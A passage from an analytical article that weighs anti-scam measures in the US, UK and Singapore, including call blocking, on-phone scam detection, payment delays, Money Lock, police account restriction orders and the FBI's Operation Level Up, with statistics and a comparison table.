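Josh Bercu, who leads the US industry's group for tracing illegal calls, told state lawmakers that phone companies can't at present stop overseas calls that show a false number, because a customer's phone company doesn't know that the call began overseas. Commsrisk, a telecoms news site, objects that other countries already stop such calls or hide the false number. They can both be right, because the first American company to receive a foreign call knows where the call came from, but that information may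 be lost before the call reaches the customer's company. This is a reason to require companies to pass the information on.

A ban would still need an exception for travellers. An American who calls home from her mobile in Mexico is making a foreign call that legitimately shows a US number. If a company can't tell her phone from a scammer's equipment, a blanket block could cut her off in a real emergency.

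### Phone scams halve in Singapore

Phone companies in Singapore blocked more than 70 million potential scam calls in the first half of 2026, roughly a dozen per resident, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). More than 1.3 million subscribers have also chosen to block all calls from abroad.

| Reported cases | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
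|---|---|---|---|
| All scams | 19,644 | 16,821 | −14% |
| Scams that began with a phone call | 3,206 | 1,631 | −49% |
| Fake friend calls | 1,052 | 353 | −66% |
| Social media impersonation | 397 | 587 | +48% |

Scams that began with a phone call account for more than half of the overall fall, while all the others fell by only about 8 per cent. We would expect this if blocking worked. But Singapore had no comparison group, and it was taking many other measures at the time, including shutting down suspicious local lines and limiting each person to ten monthly-contract SIM cards.

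Some criminals have moved to other channels. In a fake friend call, the caller poses as an acquaintance and asks for money, much as in a distress scam. Criminals can do the same by hijacking a WhatsApp account and asking the owner's contacts for an emergency loan. This method accounted for 391 of the social media cases. But social media impersonation rose by only 190 cases, while fake friend calls fell by 699. Even if all 190 would otherwise have been calls, the shift would explain only about a quarter of the fall.

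Nobody seems to have published how many of the 70 million blocked calls were genuine. If one in a thousand was, the companies blocked 70,000 genuine calls, about 44 times the fall in the number of phone scam cases. Subscribers can at least choose whether to refuse foreign calls, but parents who do may miss a son phoning from a hospital in London.

Singapore is also making genuine contact easier to recognise, which few anti-fraud measures attempt. Government agencies send their texts under a single name, gov.sg, which 84 per cent of the public recognises. The police say no scam text has come from it so far. Major banks now send an app notification when they call a customer, who can check for it instead of judging the clerk's voice. This doesn't help people who don't use the app.

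### A phone that listens for scams

Once a call gets through, software on the phone can still monitor the conversation for signs of a scam. In March 2025 Google released such a detector to English-speaking Americans with a Pixel 9 or newer phone, and later extended it to some other countries. An AI model on the phone looks for patterns common in scams, such as an urgent demand for gift cards, and warns the user with a sound or vibration and a message. Google says the audio stays on the phone. Users have to switch the feature on, and the phone beeps to alert the other person that it is running.

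The model responds to what the caller says, so a better voice clone doesn't help the scammer avoid detection. It might miss the sobbing at the start of a call like Brightwell's, but a supposed lawyer who wants cash and tells her to mislead her bank is much easier to detect. She would still have to notice the alert while holding the phone to her ear, and believe it over what sounded like her daughter.

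Google gave no error rates when it launched the feature, so it is hard to say how often it would help. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 calls are scams, and that the software catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would give 9 correct warnings and about 10 false ones. People ignored most browser warnings about certificates, which were nearly always false alarms, so they may also start to ignore phone warnings that are wrong about half the time.

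The buyer pays for this protection, and a Pixel 9 cost $799 at launch. It doesn't protect people who have landlines or old phones, or who speak a language the model doesn't cover. Some other products check for an artificial voice instead of a scam, and their errors vary unpredictably by language and accent.

### Slowing the payment down

Before a British customer pays someone new, the bank usually compares the name the customer typed with the name on the account. A criminal who claimed that his own account belonged to a court would trigger a warning, but he can avoid it by telling the victim to pay a "clerk" and giving the name on the account. The check is cheap and causes honest customers little trouble beyond the occasional warning about a nickname. In Singapore, banks dropped payment nicknames in June 2026 because scammers used them to pose as other people or organisations.

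A delay is more effective because distress scams depend on urgency. Brightwell's daughter texted on her lunch break, so holding the cash until the afternoon would probably have been enough to stop the scam. British banks can now hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before, and the refund rule gives them a financial reason to do so. In Singapore, major banks impose a waiting period when a customer raises a transfer limit or changes contact details. Since October 2025 they have also blocked or held some transfers that would drain a large account.

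The delay also affects honest customers, and a few hours can matter to someone who really needs to pay a hospital or a bail agent. Nobody has a good count of how many such payments banks hold. A bank could reduce the harm by releasing the money as soon as the customer reaches the relative on a known number.

Bank staff are the main defence when the victim wants cash. In a 2019 trial of training from AARP, trained staff saved customers 16 times as much money as untrained staff did. But a few large cases can greatly change such totals, and AARP was evaluating its own programme. Scammers also prepare victims for the cashier's questions, as Brightwell's caller did. Staff may do better to ask whether anyone has told the customer to keep the payment secret than to ask what it is for.

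Other measures let customers set up safeguards in advance, while they are calm. Singapore's compulsory retirement savings scheme lets members name up to two trusted contacts, who receive copies of notifications about important transactions. The contacts can raise the alarm but don't control the money. This helps members who have someone reliable to name more than those who have nobody, or whose trusted contact is the one taking the money.

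Singapore's banks also offer Money Lock, which lets customers set aside savings that can't be transferred online. By June 2026, about 589,000 customers had locked almost S$49 billion, an average of about S$83,000 each. Those savings are much safer from a hurried transfer, but the total doesn't measure how much fraud the lock has prevented. Customers who have already thought about scams are probably the most likely to use it.

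### When police restrict the account

Some victims keep paying after their bank and the police have told them they are being scammed. Since July 2025, Singapore's police have been able to order banks to restrict such a person's accounts. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025), before issuing an order an officer must reasonably believe that the person will transfer money to a scammer, withdraw cash for one or borrow for a scammer's benefit.

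The police are supposed to use the power as a last resort. The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025) reports that they consider whether the person has already sent money and is still in touch with the scammer. An order lasts 30 days, and the police can renew it up to five times, for a total of six months. By default it goes to seven large retail banks, so it might not cover money held elsewhere.

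The police issued only 18 orders in the first year. *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, reports that nine of the first 12 were still in force by mid-February. The police had lifted one because the person no longer seemed to be at risk, and two had expired after the maximum number of renewals. The police were presumably still worried about those two people when the orders expired.

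Ten of the 12 people had asked for money for daily expenses, and the police approved the requests. But an adult who has to ask the police for grocery money has lost a good deal of independence. A less restrictive order could allow regular bills and cap other payments. The banks said this would require major changes to their systems, and the government decided not to make it a priority. With so few orders, it might be cheaper for bank staff to handle the exceptions by hand than to change the systems.

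In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a bystander may pull back a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain, Mill thought the man should be warned and then left to decide for himself. A short payment hold fits the first case well. A restriction order is harder to justify in Mill's terms, because the police use it on people they have already tried to persuade.

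The best defence of the orders is that these people still don't understand what they are choosing. A man who thinks he is paying a real investigator hasn't decided to give his savings to a thief, and the thief may be contradicting the police every day. That argument seems strong enough to justify a rare, temporary order that someone can challenge. It would be weaker if police used the orders against people who were merely making risky investments. The orders would seldom stop a distress scam, which can be over before the police hear of it.

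### Warning people in the middle of a scam

The FBI instead tries to persuade victims to stop paying. In Operation Level Up, which began in January 2024, agents use complaints to IC3 to find people still paying into fraudulent cryptocurrency investments, then email and phone them. By the end of 2025 they had notified more than 8,100 people, 77 per cent of whom hadn't known they were in a scam. Senate Aging Committee staff put the estimated savings at more than $511 million, or about $63,000 per person notified.

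The FBI doesn't appear to have published a formula for this estimate. The clearest explanation comes from an agent in WMAR-2 News' *The FBI is calling*, who described an earlier total of $318 million as "additional funds that people had planned to send to the scammers". The estimate therefore seems to depend on what victims say they were about to do:

estimated savings = sum of the further payments that notified victims say they had planned

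People can't always know what they would have done. Some would have run out of money or become suspicious before sending everything they had planned, and others may send more after the FBI's call. The amounts are at least plausible, since the average loss in an investment fraud complaint to IC3 was about $118,500 in 2025, nearly twice the claimed saving per person. The FBI also describes rescuing particular people that year, including a man who was about to cash out $750,000 from his retirement account and a woman who was going to sell her house to invest $500,000.

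The programme could be worthwhile even if the estimate is far too high. In 2025 agents notified 3,780 people and claimed savings of about $226 million. Assuming $1,000 of staff time per case, the work would pay for itself if 2 per cent of those savings were real. But $226 million is about 3 per cent of the $7.2 billion that Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment fraud that year, so most victims still lose their money without hearing from an agent in time.

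Distrust can also lead victims to dismiss real warnings. Karen, who told WMAR-2 that she had invested perhaps more than $3 million, got an email from the FBI saying it thought criminals were defrauding her. "I thought it was a scam," she said. Agents will offer a way to verify their identity, according to TribLive's *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes proactively calling victims*. A criminal can do the same, so it is safer to look up the local FBI office independently and call it.

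Singapore's police send texts instead. In three operations with banks in the first half of 2026, they alerted more than 9,180 victims and say they averted over S$99.5 million in losses, or about S$10,800 per person. Texting is much cheaper than having an agent phone each victim, though this estimate also depends on what people would have done without the warning.

### Cash, gold and couriers

There may still be time to freeze money after a bank transfer. In the cases it handled for people aged 60 and over in 2025, the FBI's recovery team froze half of the $65.4 million lost, a slightly lower share than in its cases overall. The team has much less chance of recovering a box of cash. About 725 people complained to the FBI that year about scams in which a courier collected gold or other valuables, and they lost $311.8 million, an average of about $430,000.

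Singapore's police are training staff at banks and at dealers in gold and jewellery to question customers who may be buying for a scammer. By June 2026 Singapore had also restricted the bank accounts or other services of 1,423 people who had moved money for scammers. These restrictions can stop the next theft, but some people who move the money are victims too. The American whose account received $1.3 million from an older house buyer in Missouri had himself fallen for a scam, and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

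Singapore's progress may have done little for older people. Multiplying the number of victims aged 65 and over by their average loss, both from police figures, gives total losses of about S$104 million in the first half of 2025 and S$103 million a year later. Losses for everyone else fell by about 22 per cent. A few huge losses can skew the averages, but scammers' continuing use of cash and gold could be part of the reason older people's losses barely fell. Cash and gold are common in scams by people posing as officials, and 41 per cent of the victims of those scams were 65 or over.

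### How the measures compare

| Measure | Who pays | Whom it misses | Genuine calls or payments blocked | Overrides an adult's decision? | Evidence that it reduces fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent checks on cloning | Toolmakers and their customers | People cloned with lax or open-source tools | None, but some honest cloning | No | None; one test found large gaps |
| Watermarks and labels | Toolmakers | Nearly everyone on an ordinary call | None unless networks block marked calls | No | None for phone calls |
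| Caller authentication | Phone companies and their customers | Targets of scammers with legal numbers; users of older networks | None unless companies block unsigned calls | No | Weak; vendor data on robocalls |
| Call blocking | Phone companies and missed callers | People contacted through apps | Unknown | Only if the subscriber can't opt out | Moderate; large fall in Singapore, no control group |
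| On-phone detection | Phone buyers | People with landlines, older phones or unsupported languages | None, but false warnings | No | Weak; no error rates at launch |
| Name checks | Banks | People who pay cash or get the real account name | Few | No | Weak for distress scams |
| Payment delays | Banks and customers who wait | People with cash at home | Unknown | Briefly | Moderate but indirect |
| Trained bank staff | Banks | People whom scammers have coached | Some delays | Rarely | Moderate; one trial by the training's provider |
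| Trusted contacts and Money Lock | Customers, in time, and banks | People who don't sign up or have nobody to name | Only by the customer's choice | No | Wide use of Money Lock; effect unmeasured |
| Restriction orders | Police, banks and the restricted person | Victims of quick scams | Potentially all, until police approve them | Yes, for up to six months | Very weak; 18 orders |
| Operation Level Up | Taxpayers | People the FBI can't find or convince | None | No | Moderate; relies on victims' stated plans |
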